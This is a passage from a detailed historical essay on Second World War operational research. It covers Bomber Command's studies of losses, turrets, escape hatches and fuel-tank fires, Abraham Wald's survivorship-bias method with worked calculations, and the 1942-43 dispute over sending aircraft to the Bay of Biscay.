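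An earlier study by the section had found the opposite. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, the scientists counted how many introductory trips each missing pilot had made, either as a second pilot or on an easier operation. Pilots with fewer than three such trips had lasted an average of about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. The command then required every Halifax pilot to make cross-country training flights, two or three trips as second pilot and two minelaying operations before he captained a bomber on a main raid. Later reports for two of the groups also found that inexperience was the major cause of losses.

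Both studies may have been right for their time. Dyson wrote in his 1979 memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (excerpted in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*) that experience reduced losses in 1942 but no longer did by 1944. In the big raids of 1942, crews from training units had a higher loss rate than the regular groups, which fits his account. A practised pilot could perhaps navigate better then, or shake off a fighter that a controller had brought up behind him. By 1944 many fighters attacked unseen, and practice was little help against them.

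The Halifax figures are weak evidence on their own, however, because they cover only pilots who went missing. If every pilot ran a 5 per cent risk on every operation, regardless of experience, missing pilots who had been in their squadrons long enough to fly only three operations would have lasted an average of two. Missing pilots who had been there long enough to fly 18 would have lasted about eight. The scientists could therefore have found the same gap even if introductory trips had no effect, provided that the pilots with few trips had mostly joined their squadrons recently.

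Dyson's method was better because it also counted the crews who came back. It could still have missed a benefit from experience if experienced crews did more dangerous jobs on the same raid. He gives no totals, so we can't tell how small a benefit his test could have detected.

### Fighters that attacked from below

Many of the fighters that crews never saw had guns that fired upwards at about 60 degrees. The Germans called this arrangement *Schräge Musik*, or "crooked music". The pilot flew underneath a bomber, which he could see outlined against the sky, and fired into it. Dyson wrote that these guns destroyed thousands of bombers, and he considered not discovering them the section's greatest failure.

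The section did have some clues. Airmen who had been shot down and evaded capture had not seen what hit them, and experience no longer improved a crew's chances of survival. Many bombers were also lost for unknown reasons, including 2,072 (36 per cent) of the roughly 5,800 that 429sqn.ca lists as lost between July 1942 and May 1945. But these clues did not point only to upward-firing guns, because a fighter with ordinary guns could also surprise a crew by climbing towards it from below and behind.

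Dyson's accounts of what the section knew conflict. In his 1979 memoir, he wrote that the scientists had a theory called "Upward-Firing Guns" to explain why experience no longer saved bombers. In *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, a 1998 interview, he said they discovered the guns only after the war. In 2006 he wrote that they had learned of them too late to do anything. Bomber Command seems to have had an accurate description by July 1944, with a tentative estimate that 10 or 20 per cent of German night fighters carried the guns. Some of the scientists may have suspected the truth without being able to prove it, but Dyson's recollections are too inconsistent to show whether they did.

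If the section had understood these attacks, it might not have recommended removing turrets. The obvious response to attacks from below is to let the crew see and shoot downwards. In late 1943 the command apparently planned to fit its main bomber types with a single heavy machine gun underneath.

Fighters may also have attacked from below partly because the tail turret made it dangerous to approach from directly behind. Without the turret, even a fighter with no upward-firing guns could have approached a bomber from behind and attacked without hurrying. Dyson's study could not measure this danger, because it compared experienced gunners with inexperienced ones, so every bomber in it had gunners and the German pilots knew that.

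Bomber Command could have tested the idea by removing the turrets from a few squadrons and comparing their losses with those of similar squadrons on the same raids. It would have needed about 4,300 sorties of each kind for a fall in the loss rate from 4 to 3.2 per cent to equal two standard errors. This was feasible, since the command flew nearly 300,000 night sorties during the war. Even a successful trial would have left some doubt, because the Germans might have changed their tactics once they noticed that some bombers could not shoot back.

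The Americans came closer to removing their bombers' turrets. In 1944 engineers and scientists advised the US Army Air Forces to strip most of the guns and armour from the B-29, the heavy bomber used against Japan, so that it could fly faster and carry more bombs. The air force followed this advice for only part of its fleet. Bell built about 300 of a lighter version, the B-29B, with guns only in its tail, and one wing flew these planes on night raids against Japanese oil targets in the last months of the war. General Curtis LeMay had already sent B-29s to Tokyo in March 1945 without most of their guns or ammunition.

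We can infer little from this about what would have happened over Germany, because Japan's night defences were much weaker. The B-29B also kept its tail guns, so it was a less drastic change than Smeed and Dyson wanted. Japanese fighters did use upward-firing guns, and Dyson said they shot down quite a lot of B-29s without the Americans discovering how.

### Whether the advice ever reached Harris

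The story of the turret proposal depends on Dyson's word. His 1979 memoir and 2006 account agree on the two turrets, the crew of five and the extra 50 miles an hour, but the Air Ministry's history does not mention the idea where it describes the section's work on aircraft vulnerability and gunners' ammunition. According to Dyson, Dickins, the head of the section, disliked the proposal because Harris would not want to hear it, and never pressed it seriously, so Harris may never have had to decide on it.

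Dyson illustrated how Dickins treated his commander, Harris, by describing what happened when a sergeant brought in a map of a raid on Frankfurt. The map showed where the bombs had fallen, with a circle drawn three miles from the aiming point. Dickins remarked that very few bombs were inside the circle and told her to redraw it at five miles before the map went to Harris.

The section did recommend a much milder way to save weight. Heavy bombers could carry 18,000 rounds of machine-gun ammunition, weighing over 1,000 pounds. The scientists found that 2,000 rounds in the rear turret were enough for 99 per cent of combats, so they suggested carrying 3,000 there instead of the full 10,000, which would have saved about 400 pounds. They also advised keeping the storage space, so the command could have returned to full loads at once if German tactics changed, far more easily than it could have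 put turrets back.

The command was also willing to do without protection in at least one case. Early in 1944 the section studied the armoured clothing that American crews wore and found that it would prevent only one slight or moderate casualty per thousand man-sorties, while its weight would tire the men and probably do more harm than good, so the British did not make body armour for their bomber crews. But the armour would have been a new addition, whereas Smeed and Dyson wanted to remove guns that crews already relied on.

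Harris wanted his bombers to have better guns. Knifton (2020), in *Bomber Harris, not a happy man (3)*, describes the Rose turret, which carried American .50-calibre machine guns. The RAF ordered 600 in June 1944, but its bombers had received only about 180 by the end of the war. Harris called this turret the only improvement to his heavy bombers' defensive guns after 1942, and accused the people responsible for turrets of "an extraordinary disregard for Bomber Command's requirements". Dickins would have had to persuade Harris that his bombers did not need most of their guns.

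Some historians think Harris would have been more willing to listen than Dyson suggests. Wakelam, in *The Science of Bombing*, finds a "remarkable intellectual flexibility" at Bomber Command, as he had in his doctoral thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006). Minutes that Wakelam published include an example of Harris agreeing quickly. On 10 February 1944 Dickins sent Harris's deputy a study calling for new tactics against night fighters. A committee endorsed it, and on 25 February Harris replied, "I agree. Most of this has already been in our minds".

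On 22 March the groups received a letter describing the new tactics. Eight days later the command sent its bombers to Nuremberg and planned no diversions. The route included a straight leg of about 250 miles and passed close to two of the beacons where German fighters gathered. Harris had agreed to the advice, but his headquarters evidently did not follow it on every raid.

Wakelam quotes Dickins's recollection that headquarters welcomed frank advice even when nobody had asked for it, though Dickins had every reason to remember it that way. In a review of *The Science of Bombing*, Gordon criticises the book for relying too heavily on the section's own history, which Dickins signed. In one chapter, 21 of the first 30 notes refer to it. He still considers the book valuable because Wakelam also worked through many original records that other historians had neglected.

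The review also says that Wakelam searched those records for a pattern in which a commander or senior staff officer brought a problem to the section, the scientists studied it and made recommendations, and the officers put them into practice. Such a search will mostly find successes. The turret proposal did not follow the pattern, because nobody at headquarters had asked whether bombers needed gunners. So Wakelam may be right that Harris took advice well when he had asked for it, and Dyson may also be right that some unwelcome ideas never reached Harris's office.

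*It won't work* (Harris, 1943), a note to his deputy that February, also shows how scathing Harris could be about an idea he disliked. He called one scheme tripe "of the wildest description" and objected to diverting Lancasters to a wild goose chase. He was probably writing about the bouncing bomb, which his crews used to breach two German dams three months later. If so, he gave way despite his first reaction, and a hostile reply to the turret proposal might not have been final either.

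### Escape hatches and burning fuel tanks

Other advice failed even though it didn't challenge anyone's beliefs about how to fight. The section found that 29 per cent of missing Halifax crewmen had survived to become prisoners, compared with 17 per cent for the Stirling, an older heavy bomber, and 11 per cent for the Lancaster. If Lancaster crews had survived at the Halifax rate, about 1,260 more men would have lived for every 1,000 Lancasters lost with seven men aboard.

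Mike O'Loughlin, who shared an office with Dyson, blamed the Lancaster's escape hatch. According to the 1979 memoir, the hatch was 22 inches wide, two inches narrower than the Halifax's, and a man had to get through it in the dark wearing a bulky flying suit and a parachute harness. The section thought there were several causes. The Lancaster was narrow inside, with a small forward compartment and a poor rear exit. It may also have been more likely to break up in the air, and it flew higher, where a man without his oxygen mask had less time to get out.

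Halifaxes usually had a higher loss rate, so these figures do not mean that a Halifax was safer to fly in. If 89 per cent of men in lost Lancasters died and 71 per cent of men in lost Halifaxes, the risk of death was equal when the Halifax's loss rate was 25 per cent higher than the Lancaster's. A better exit would have given Lancaster crews a better chance of getting out of an aircraft that was already less likely to be lost.

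The section suggested a new hatch in the rear floor, changes to stop the existing hatches jamming, and more practice in emergency drill. O'Loughlin spent about two years trying to get the hatch enlarged. Dyson wrote in 1979 that O'Loughlin "ultimately" succeeded, but said in 1998, in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, that O'Loughlin never did before the war ended. Both accounts could be true if the command agreed to a larger hatch too late for it to reach the crews.

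Dyson often compared these crews with American crews shot down by day, about half of whom escaped from their bombers. His figures for all of Bomber Command are 47,130 men killed on operations and 12,790 who baled out and survived, a survival rate of 21 per cent. He believed this rate could have come close to the American one if commanders had cared enough. That seems too optimistic, because the Americans could see their way out and may have had more warning before they were hit.

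The Air Ministry considered fire the greatest single danger to a bomber. Because most lost British bombers had come down in enemy territory, the scientists studied German aircraft shot down over Britain instead. In September 1942 they found that about a quarter had fallen in flames, and suggested the proportion was similar for British bombers. They thought the fires usually began when a single shot ignited the mixture of air and petrol vapour in a partly empty tank. Replacing the air above the petrol with nitrogen could prevent this.

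The Royal Aircraft Establishment tested the theory on two 40-gallon tanks, each holding 10 gallons of petrol. Its staff fired one incendiary round into the space above the petrol in each tank, and both tanks exploded immediately. The test showed that a single round could destroy a tank, but not how often this happened in combat. Still, the possible benefit of nitrogen was considerable. If such explosions caused a quarter of all losses and nitrogen prevented half of them, a loss rate of 4 per cent would fall to 3.5 per cent.

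Trials and discussions dragged on until April 1943, when Bomber Command demanded that all its four-engined bombers get enough nitrogen for a seven-hour flight as soon as possible. The work had the highest priority, but the first bomber with the system did not fly on operations until April 1944. The equipment had several defects, and the command had to withdraw the aircraft carrying it. The programme had made little further progress when the war ended a year later.

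## Estimating where the lost bombers had been hit

Bomber Command's scientists could not examine their own lost bombers, so they studied German wrecks instead. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised another method, which used the number and position of the holes in the aircraft that returned to estimate what had happened to the rest.

Such work risks survivorship bias, the error of treating the surviving cases as if they represented all cases. The error is also common outside war. An example from the economics blog Conversable Economist is averaging the returns of today's mutual funds, which leaves out the funds that did badly and closed. Wald's bombers have become the standard illustration, but the popular version of his story goes well beyond the evidence.

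### The legend and the surviving papers

In the popular story, American officers in 1943 must choose where to armour their bombers, because armour is too heavy to put everywhere. They find many holes in the fuselages of returning bombers and few around the engines, so they plan to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the bombers hit there did not return. The officers take his advice. In Outlook India's version, the RAF rather than the Americans added armour where Wald advised, and its losses fell.

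Wald did work on this problem. He came from Cluj, in what is now Romania, lost his academic post in Austria because he was Jewish, and moved to the United States. During the war he belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which did calculations for the American military. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on estimating the vulnerability of aircraft.

Wald's memoranda survived partly by luck. W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group's research, took home many loose papers when its office closed in 1946. Around 1980 he brought a box of them to Phil DePoy at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation for the US Navy. DePoy read everything, decided that only Wald's papers were worth saving, and published them in July 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

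Wald's memoranda are almost entirely mathematics. He never tells anyone to armour the engines or any other part. He comes closest near the end of the last memorandum, where he writes that results like his "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". But the raid he is discussing there is invented, and he describes most of his other examples as hypothetical too.

The part of the story about the officers comes from Wallis, who published a memoir of the group in 1980. In a short reply to comments on the memoir, he recalled that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts that showed the most hits on returning aircraft. According to Wallis, Wald reasoned that returning aircraft would show fewer hits on the more vulnerable parts because aircraft hit there were less likely to return.

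Casselman wrote *The Legend of Abraham Wald* to show how little evidence there was for the story. After he had written it, the statistician Stephen Stigler told him about this reply, and Casselman conceded that his indignation had been "overblown". Stigler had heard his father and Wallis, both members of the group, discuss the work. He described it in a 1989 letter to *Nature*, which Casselman thinks may have started the legend.

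So there is fair evidence that officers leaned towards armouring the wrong parts, although Wallis wrote his account nearly 40 years later. Nobody seems to have found a record of a wartime decision that followed from Wald's work. As Casselman understands it, the group generally answered the services' questions and left them to decide how to use the answers. But Wallis wrote a wartime note, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which may have gone further than answering questions. DePoy kept only Wald's papers from the box, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that nobody acted on Wald's work.

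The picture that usually goes with the story, an aircraft outline covered in red dots, has no wartime source. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, who spoke at web design conferences and knew of no earlier drawing. Around 2005, Moll put made-up dots on an outline of what he thought was a commercial aircraft. Liu thinks it was a C-47 military transport. The version most people now see is based on a Lockheed Ventura, a twin-engined bomber. A Wikimedia user called McGeddon uploaded it in 2016 and redrew it in 2021.

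### How many hits it took to bring down an aircraft

Wald began by ignoring where the hits were. He assumed that an analyst knew how many aircraft had gone into combat, how many had returned, and how many hits each returning aircraft had taken. He also assumed that enemy fire had brought down every missing aircraft.

In his first example, 400 aircraft go into combat and 20 fail to return. Of the 380 that come back, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five.

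Let *q* be the chance that an aircraft survives a hit, given that it has survived any earlier ones. If *q* is the same for every hit, an aircraft survives two hits with probability q² and *j* hits with probability q^j.

To find *q*, Wald imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, which would mark an aircraft without harming it. Every aircraft would then come home, and an analyst could count all the hits. Let b_j be the share of the force that would return with *j* marks, and a_j the share that really did return with *j* hits. Real bullets allow only a fraction q^j of the first group to survive, so

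a_j = q^j × b_j, which means b_j = a_j / q^j

The aircraft with at least one mark make up 1 − a₀ of the force, where a₀ is the share that returned without a hit. Adding up all the b_j therefore gives Wald's equation:

a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

With the figures from the example, it becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The left side falls steadily as *q* rises, so only one value of *q* satisfies the equation. That value is about 0.851, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down.

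Casselman found the dummy bullets obscure and derived the equation without them, by working backwards from the aircraft with the most hits. Two aircraft returned with five hits. If 85.1 per cent of aircraft survive a fifth hit, then 2/0.851, or 2.35, must have taken a fifth hit. The aircraft that survived a fourth hit were those 2.35 and the 2 that returned with exactly four, so 4.35/0.851, or 5.1, must have taken a fourth hit. Continuing in this way gives 80 aircraft that took a first hit, which is right, because 320 of the 400 took none. A wrong value of *q* gives a wrong total; 0.9, for example, gives only 72.

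| Hit | Aircraft that took it | Aircraft it brought down | Aircraft that returned with exactly this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.0 | 11.9 | 32 |
| Second | 36.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Third | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

About 12 of the 20 missing aircraft fell to their first hit, because many more aircraft took a first hit than a later one. The calculation treats first hits as no deadlier than later ones. As a check on the answer, the table shows about 134 hits in all, of which 20, or 15 per cent, were fatal.

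A second example shows why a loss rate is a poor measure of how tough an aircraft is. In this example, 20 per cent of the force fails to return, four times the share in the first, but *q* is 0.87, almost the same as before. The aircraft are about as hard to bring down, but 70 per cent of them are hit at least once, compared with 20 per cent in the first example.

Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. For a force of 500 aircraft with nearly the same proportions as in the first example, Wald calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for *q* of 0.80 to 0.91, so the chance that a hit brought down an aircraft could be as low as 9 per cent or as high as 20 per cent. An analyst would need records from many raids to narrow this range much.

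The estimate also depends on *q* staying the same from hit to hit, although damage may well weaken an aircraft. Wald next assumed only that each hit was at least as dangerous as the one before. The equation then has a separate unknown for each hit, and many sets of values satisfy it. He could no longer calculate the chance of surviving a given number of hits, but he could find the lowest chance that fitted the data.

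| Hits | Chance of surviving them all if *q* is constant | Lowest chance that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

The 9 per cent comes from an extreme case in which the first four hits never bring an aircraft down and the fifth nearly always does. All 20 missing aircraft would then have taken five hits, so only 2 of the 22 aircraft hit five times, or 9 per cent, would have returned. The data from the returning aircraft don't rule this out. So the number of aircraft brought down by their first hit could be zero, and it is at most twelve.

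Fe (*Gone with the Planes*, 2022) sees this as an early example of partial identification, an approach that Charles Manski later developed. Researchers who use it report the whole range of answers that the data allow, and show how each further assumption narrows that range. Wald narrowed a range this way in another example, which used slightly different data. He assumed that a plane's chance of surviving each hit was between 10 and 20 per cent lower than its chance of surviving the previous one. Its chance of surviving three hits then had to be between 43 and 48 per cent, and its chance of surviving five between 9 and 15 per cent.

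An analyst can learn a good deal about vulnerability from the returning aircraft if they know how many set out and are willing to make assumptions about the hits. Fe also writes that the returning aircraft revealed little about vulnerability, which undersells the method.

### Which hits were dangerous

Only the fifth of Wald's eight memoranda comes close to the popular story. In it, he divides the aircraft into parts and estimates how dangerous a hit on each part is.

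Let *g* be the share of all hits that strike a given part, and *h* that part's share of the holes on returning aircraft. If an aircraft survives a hit on the part with probability q_part, then survivable hits on it make up g × q_part of all hits. Survivable hits of every kind make up *q* of all hits. If earlier hits make no difference, the part's share of the holes on returning aircraft is therefore h = g × q_part / q. Rearranging this gives

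q_part = (h / g) × q

Wald applied the formula to another invented raid, in which 359 of 400 twin-engined aircraft return with a total of 202 hits. Of the returning aircraft, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, so *q* is 0.85. He assumed that each part's share of the hits matched its share of the area facing the enemy. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

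| Part | Share of area | Holes on returning aircraft | Share of holes | Chance that a hit brings the aircraft down | Aircraft lost to such hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% | 29 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% | 5 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% | 6 |
| Other parts | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% | 1 |

The engines of the returning aircraft had 39 holes, fewer than the 54 or so expected from their area, because many aircraft hit there had not returned. Engine hits accounted for about 70 per cent of the losses, although only 27 per cent of all hits struck the engines. An officer who armoured the part with the most holes would have chosen the fuselage, which had twice as many as the engines.

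A hit on the fuel system was as dangerous as the average hit, and about three times as dangerous as a hit on the fuselage, even though the fuel system's share of the holes almost matched its share of the area. Such a match doesn't show that a part was safe. A fairly safe part should have more than its share of holes, because holes in dangerous parts are lost along with the aircraft.

Where armour should go also depends on how easily plates can be fitted in each place and how well they would stop a shell there. But if armour worked equally well everywhere, each square foot of it on the engines would save about two and a half times as many aircraft as on the fuel system, and over seven times as many as on the fuselage. So the advice that the legend attributes to Wald would have been right for this imaginary aircraft.

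In the eighth memorandum he also separated the hits by weapon. This time 634 aircraft attack and 32 fail to return. The rest have 399 holes between them: 294 from anti-aircraft shells, 50 from 20-millimetre aircraft cannon and 55 from machine guns. The table gives the chance that a single hit of each kind brings down an aircraft.

| Weapon | Forward fuselage | Engines | Fuel system | Other parts | Anywhere |
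|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft shell | 5% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 mm cannon | 8% | 53% | 7% | 3% | 18% |
| Machine gun | 19% | 14% | 7% | 3% | 9% |

Cannon made only 13 per cent of the holes on returning aircraft but caused roughly a third of the losses. Counting those holes would therefore mislead someone choosing which weapon to guard against, as well as which part to armour.

Some of the legend appears to come from this table. According to Outlook India, Wald calculated that a cannon shell in the engine was the most dangerous hit, followed by a hit on the cockpit. Those hits have the two highest figures in the table, but the figures describe an imaginary raid, not the RAF's losses. Even for a real raid they would be unreliable, because each is based on only seven holes.

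### When the assumptions fail

Bombers also went missing because of collisions, engine failures and navigation errors. In his equation, Wald counted all these losses as caused by enemy fire, which made hits seem more dangerous than they were. If 5 of the 20 missing aircraft in his first example had crashed without being hit, 75 aircraft would have been hit instead of 80. The estimated chance that a hit was fatal would then fall from 15 per cent to 12.

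The figures for separate parts can show when this error is large, because no part can have a survival rate above 100 per cent. In the twin-engined example, the formula gives a 98 per cent chance of surviving a hit on "other parts" when *q* is 0.85, and a chance above 100 per cent when *q* is above about 0.863. So if Wald had the right shares of hits for each part, no more than about 6 of the 41 losses could have happened without a hit.

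Those shares are the weakest point of the method. Wald explained that if all the holes on returning aircraft were in one of two parts, either the enemy had never hit the other part or every hit on it had been fatal. Records of returning aircraft cannot show which is true, so the analyst has to learn from another source where hits fall. Wald suggested working it out from the spread of the enemy's fire, or firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where they struck.

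A modest error in the assumed shares of hits can change the conclusion. Wald assumed that 27 per cent of hits struck the engines. If the true share was 19 per cent, perhaps because most of the fire came from an angle that partly hid the engines, the same 39 holes would mean that an engine hit was no more dangerous than the average hit. If it was 35 per cent, an engine hit would have been fatal 53 per cent of the time instead of 39 per cent.

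Wallis recalled that Wald had good evidence for assuming that hits were spread evenly over the aircraft, but did not say what it was. One commenter on *selection bias and bombers* (2008), a blog post that retells the story, asks whether it was reasonable to treat enemy fire as random. The reply is that the typical error in aim may have been larger than an aeroplane. This is plausible for anti-aircraft guns firing at a distant target, but a fighter pilot at close range had more choice over which part of the aircraft to hit.

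German pilots also had some idea of where to aim. Liu reproduces a 1943 teaching poster that marks the wing between the inner engines as the most sensitive part of the B-24, an American heavy bomber. If pilots managed to concentrate their fire there, that part took more hits than its size alone would predict. An analyst who assumed that hits were proportional to area would then underestimate how many hits the lost bombers had taken there, and would judge that part safer than it was.

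Wald also showed that an analyst who didn't know the shares could still calculate the lowest possible chance of surviving a hit to a given part, by attributing every loss to that part. Suppose the 39 engine holes were in 39 different aircraft. If all 41 missing aircraft had also been lost to engine hits, 39 of the 80 aircraft hit in the engines would have survived, or 49 per cent. The same calculation for the fuselage, with 78 holes in 78 aircraft, gives a minimum of 66 per cent.

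These limits are too loose to show where armour should go. The chance of surviving a hit could be anywhere from 49 to 100 per cent for the engines and from 66 to 100 per cent for the fuselage, so the fuselage might still be the more dangerous place to be hit. Wald could say that holes were missing from the engines only because he had assumed how many should be there. The popular story omits this assumption, as if the missing holes were enough by themselves.

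### Damage reports in Bomber Command and later wars

Bomber Command's operational research section faced the same problem with real aircraft. From the bombers that returned, it inferred that few losses came from hits on the pilot and that enemy fire rarely damaged the electrical parts of gun turrets.

Survivorship bias can invalidate the inference about pilots. A British heavy bomber normally had only one pilot, so a hit that killed him would often bring down the aircraft. Few bombers would therefore return with a dead pilot, even if such hits were common.

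Comparing pilots with other crew members would have been a better test. In a hypothetical 10,000 sorties, 400 bombers fail to return, and the rest bring back 20 navigators who were hit but only 8 pilots. A hit on the navigator would seldom bring down the bomber. If the two men were equally exposed to fire, about 12 more pilots must have been hit in bombers that were lost as a result. The reports from returning aircraft would then have missed 60 per cent of the hits on pilots, although those 12 bombers would be only 3 per cent of the losses.

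The section could therefore have been right even though its evidence was biased, because a man is a small target compared with a bomber. The comparison with navigators misses cases in which one burst of fire both hit the crew and wrecked the aircraft. But those bombers would have gone down even if the pilot had been unhurt, so they do not count against the section's conclusion.

The body armour study had a similar weakness, because its estimate of one casualty prevented per thousand man-sorties could use only the wounds of men who came back. This was probably good enough for most of the crew, but armour that stopped a serious wound to the pilot might also save the bomber and everyone else aboard.

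Even so, the possible gain was small if hits that armour could stop were about as rare among missing crews as among those that returned. If pilots took one such hit per thousand sorties, and every one destroyed the bomber, armour would have saved one bomber per thousand sorties, or one in 40 of those lost at a loss rate of 4 per cent. This estimate is generous because a slightly wounded pilot could usually fly home. The section was probably right not to recommend armour for whole crews, but the case for protecting the pilot needed a separate calculation.

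The conclusion about turrets was safer. Damage to a turret's wiring might stop the guns from working, but it would not make the bomber crash, so most aircraft with such damage should have come home. The main exception would be bombers destroyed by the same burst of fire that hit the turret. Some bombers may also have been lost because they could not shoot back with a damaged turret, though probably not many if most crews that were shot down never saw the fighter that attacked them.

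The low count on returning bombers was good evidence of how often enemy fire would put a turret out of action, since about 95 per cent of bombers returned. But it proved little about whether electrical parts were unusually tough, because a part that occupied half a per cent of the target area would have only about one hole in every 200, however fragile it was.

In the note he attached to Wald's memoranda in 1980, DePoy wrote that analysts had applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars and that it was still relevant. He did not name the aircraft they had studied or mention any resulting change in armour.

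## Choosing between submarine patrols and bombing cities

The scientists mostly advised commanders on how to use the ships and aircraft they already had. In 1942 and 1943 the scientists also joined an argument about how to allocate long-range aircraft. The same four-engined bomber could attack Germany, escort convoys in mid-Atlantic or hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which the boats crossed between western France and the open ocean. Britain had too few of these aircraft for all three jobs, and Churchill, his ministers and the chiefs of staff decided where they went.

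### What an aircraft achieved in each job

Analysts could compare the anti-submarine jobs by estimating how many merchant ships each one saved. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) gives the estimates Morse and Kimball made for the second half of 1942.

| Use of the aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys known to be threatened | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 5 |
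| Escorting convoys whether threatened or not | 3 |
| Bombing the U-boat ports in France | 1 |

The figure for the Bay was calculated from averages. A hundred sorties sank an average of half a U-boat. A boat's expected time at sea was ten months, and it sank an average of 0.8 ships a month, so sinking half a boat saved four ships. Delaying the other boats saved about one more. Another pair of American analysts thought a boat sank twice as many ships a month, which would double the figures for the Bay and the ports but leave the ranking unchanged.

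Threatened convoys clearly had the first claim on aircraft. Coastal Command's own section put the benefit even higher, at 16 ships saved over an aircraft's life of 40 sorties, according to the Air Ministry. But only a few convoys were in danger at any time, and each could use only so many aircraft. It was harder to decide whether the next bomber should go to the Bay or to Germany, because nobody could express the effect of bombing a German city in terms of merchant ships saved.

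Blackett tried to compare the two uses of aircraft. In his 1953 recollections, he wrote that a Liberator, an American-built long-range bomber, saved at least half a dozen ships in about 30 sorties over the Atlantic. He wrote that if it had bombed Berlin instead, it would have dropped less than 100 tons of bombs and killed perhaps a couple of dozen people. A supporter of the bombing could answer that a large enough force might make Germany surrender, an effect that can't be measured by counting the people one aircraft killed.

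### Williams's forecast for the Bay

The case for the Bay rested on two reports that E. J. Williams wrote for Coastal Command in March and October 1942, after his work on depth settings. They introduced what the section called the density method:

sightings = area swept × surfaced U-boats per unit area

The area swept is the hours flown multiplied by the aircraft's speed and the width of the strip it searches. If a crew never missed a boat within a range *R*, the strip would be 2*R* wide. But crews overlooked some boats, and many boats dived before anyone saw them, so the section used a narrower strip that gave the right number of sightings.

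Suppose aircraft fly 5,000 hours in a month at 120 knots and search a strip five miles wide. They sweep 600 square miles an hour, or 3 million in the month. If the Bay covers 130,000 square miles and contains ten U-boats, each on the surface for a fifth of the time, an average of two are on the surface at any moment. The crews should make about 46 sightings (3,000,000 × 2/130,000).

The section could also use the equation in reverse, working out from the number of sightings and the density of boats how wide a strip the crews were really searching. From that it could tell whether a new radar was working or the Germans had found a way to counter it. The Bay suited this method unusually well because the Admiralty knew roughly how many boats were crossing and which channel they used, and at times the section could estimate their density to within about 20 per cent.

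Williams calculated in his first report that aircraft had attacked each U-boat about four times a year even in 1941, and that a 10 per cent increase in the efficiency of attacks would be enough to stop the boats operating. He presumably meant that an extra ten in every hundred attacks would sink the boat, adding about one in three to each boat's yearly risk of being sunk.

In his second report, he asked how large a force would be needed to attack each U-boat an average of once per crossing. He called this a "balanced" force. McCue explains that flying also had to be balanced between day and night, so that an hour on the surface was equally dangerous at any time. This meant flying more at night, when crews found fewer boats per hour. If aircraft searched a strip 6 miles wide by day and 3.2 miles wide by night, and day and night were equally long, about 65 per cent of the flying should have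 been at night. With any other division, the U-boats could have surfaced during the safer hours.

If attacks happened at random and averaged one per crossing, a boat would still have had a 37 per cent chance of crossing without being attacked, by the Poisson formula. If 10 to 15 per cent of attacks sank the boat, 18 to 26 per cent of boats would have been lost on a voyage out and back. That is close to the section's own forecast, which Walton gives as 20 to 25 per cent of all boats leaving the Biscay ports. Williams and his colleagues predicted that losses in the Bay would decide the whole U-boat campaign.

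### Slessor's objection to slide-rule strategy

In March 1943 the Admiralty, where Williams now worked, asked the government's Anti-U-boat Committee for 190 more heavy bombers to patrol the Bay. It soon revised the number to 175 if the U-boats had a receiver that could detect the newest British radar and 55 if they did not, but nobody in London knew whether they had one.

Weapons and Warfare reports that in the dispute that followed, Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected to moving Harris's bombers on the strength of "a theoretical calculation". Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, said that even 55 aircraft would have to come from the bombing of Germany, which Britain had promised to Stalin. He also expected German fighters to protect the U-boats.

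Churchill agreed that sinking even three or four U-boats a month in the Bay would be very important, but he would not take aircraft from the convoys or from Bomber Command to do it. The Air Ministry attributes this compromise to Slessor, the new head of Coastal Command. Either way, the extra bombers for the patrols would have to come from the United States.

Slessor thought threatened convoys should come first, so he had largely got what he wanted, but he was furious. The Admiralty had not consulted him about its plan for his own command, and he had received the paper only the day before the meeting. He called it "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". On 4 April he sent the committee his objections. In his memoirs he wrote that it was dangerously misleading to think anyone could forecast a battle or choose the weapons for it "by doing sums", because the most important factors were leadership,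 morale, courage and skill.

This was an odd complaint from Slessor, who relied on his scientists every day and whose own paper for the committee was full of calculations. In the review quoted earlier, McCue notes that Slessor also considered statistics invaluable in war "if they are properly used". Slessor seems to have accepted calculations about how to attack a U-boat but not about how to distribute an air force.

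Later in April, however, Slessor joined the head of the Navy and the senior American admiral in London in asking Washington for 72 aircraft for the Bay. The record does not show what changed his mind. In their telegram, the three men called the Bay "the trunk of the Atlantic U-boat menace" and said the branches would wither if the Allies struck there. The American chiefs of staff replied on 1 May that the spare aircraft they had forecast did not exist, and hardly any reinforcements arrived before October.

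In 1946 Slessor wrote the foreword to a history of the section by C. H. Waddington, one of its wartime heads. He praised "strategy by slide-rule" by name, and gave Blackett, Williams and several others much of the credit for the victory in the Bay. Ten years later he repeated the original complaint in his memoirs.

### What happened in the Bay

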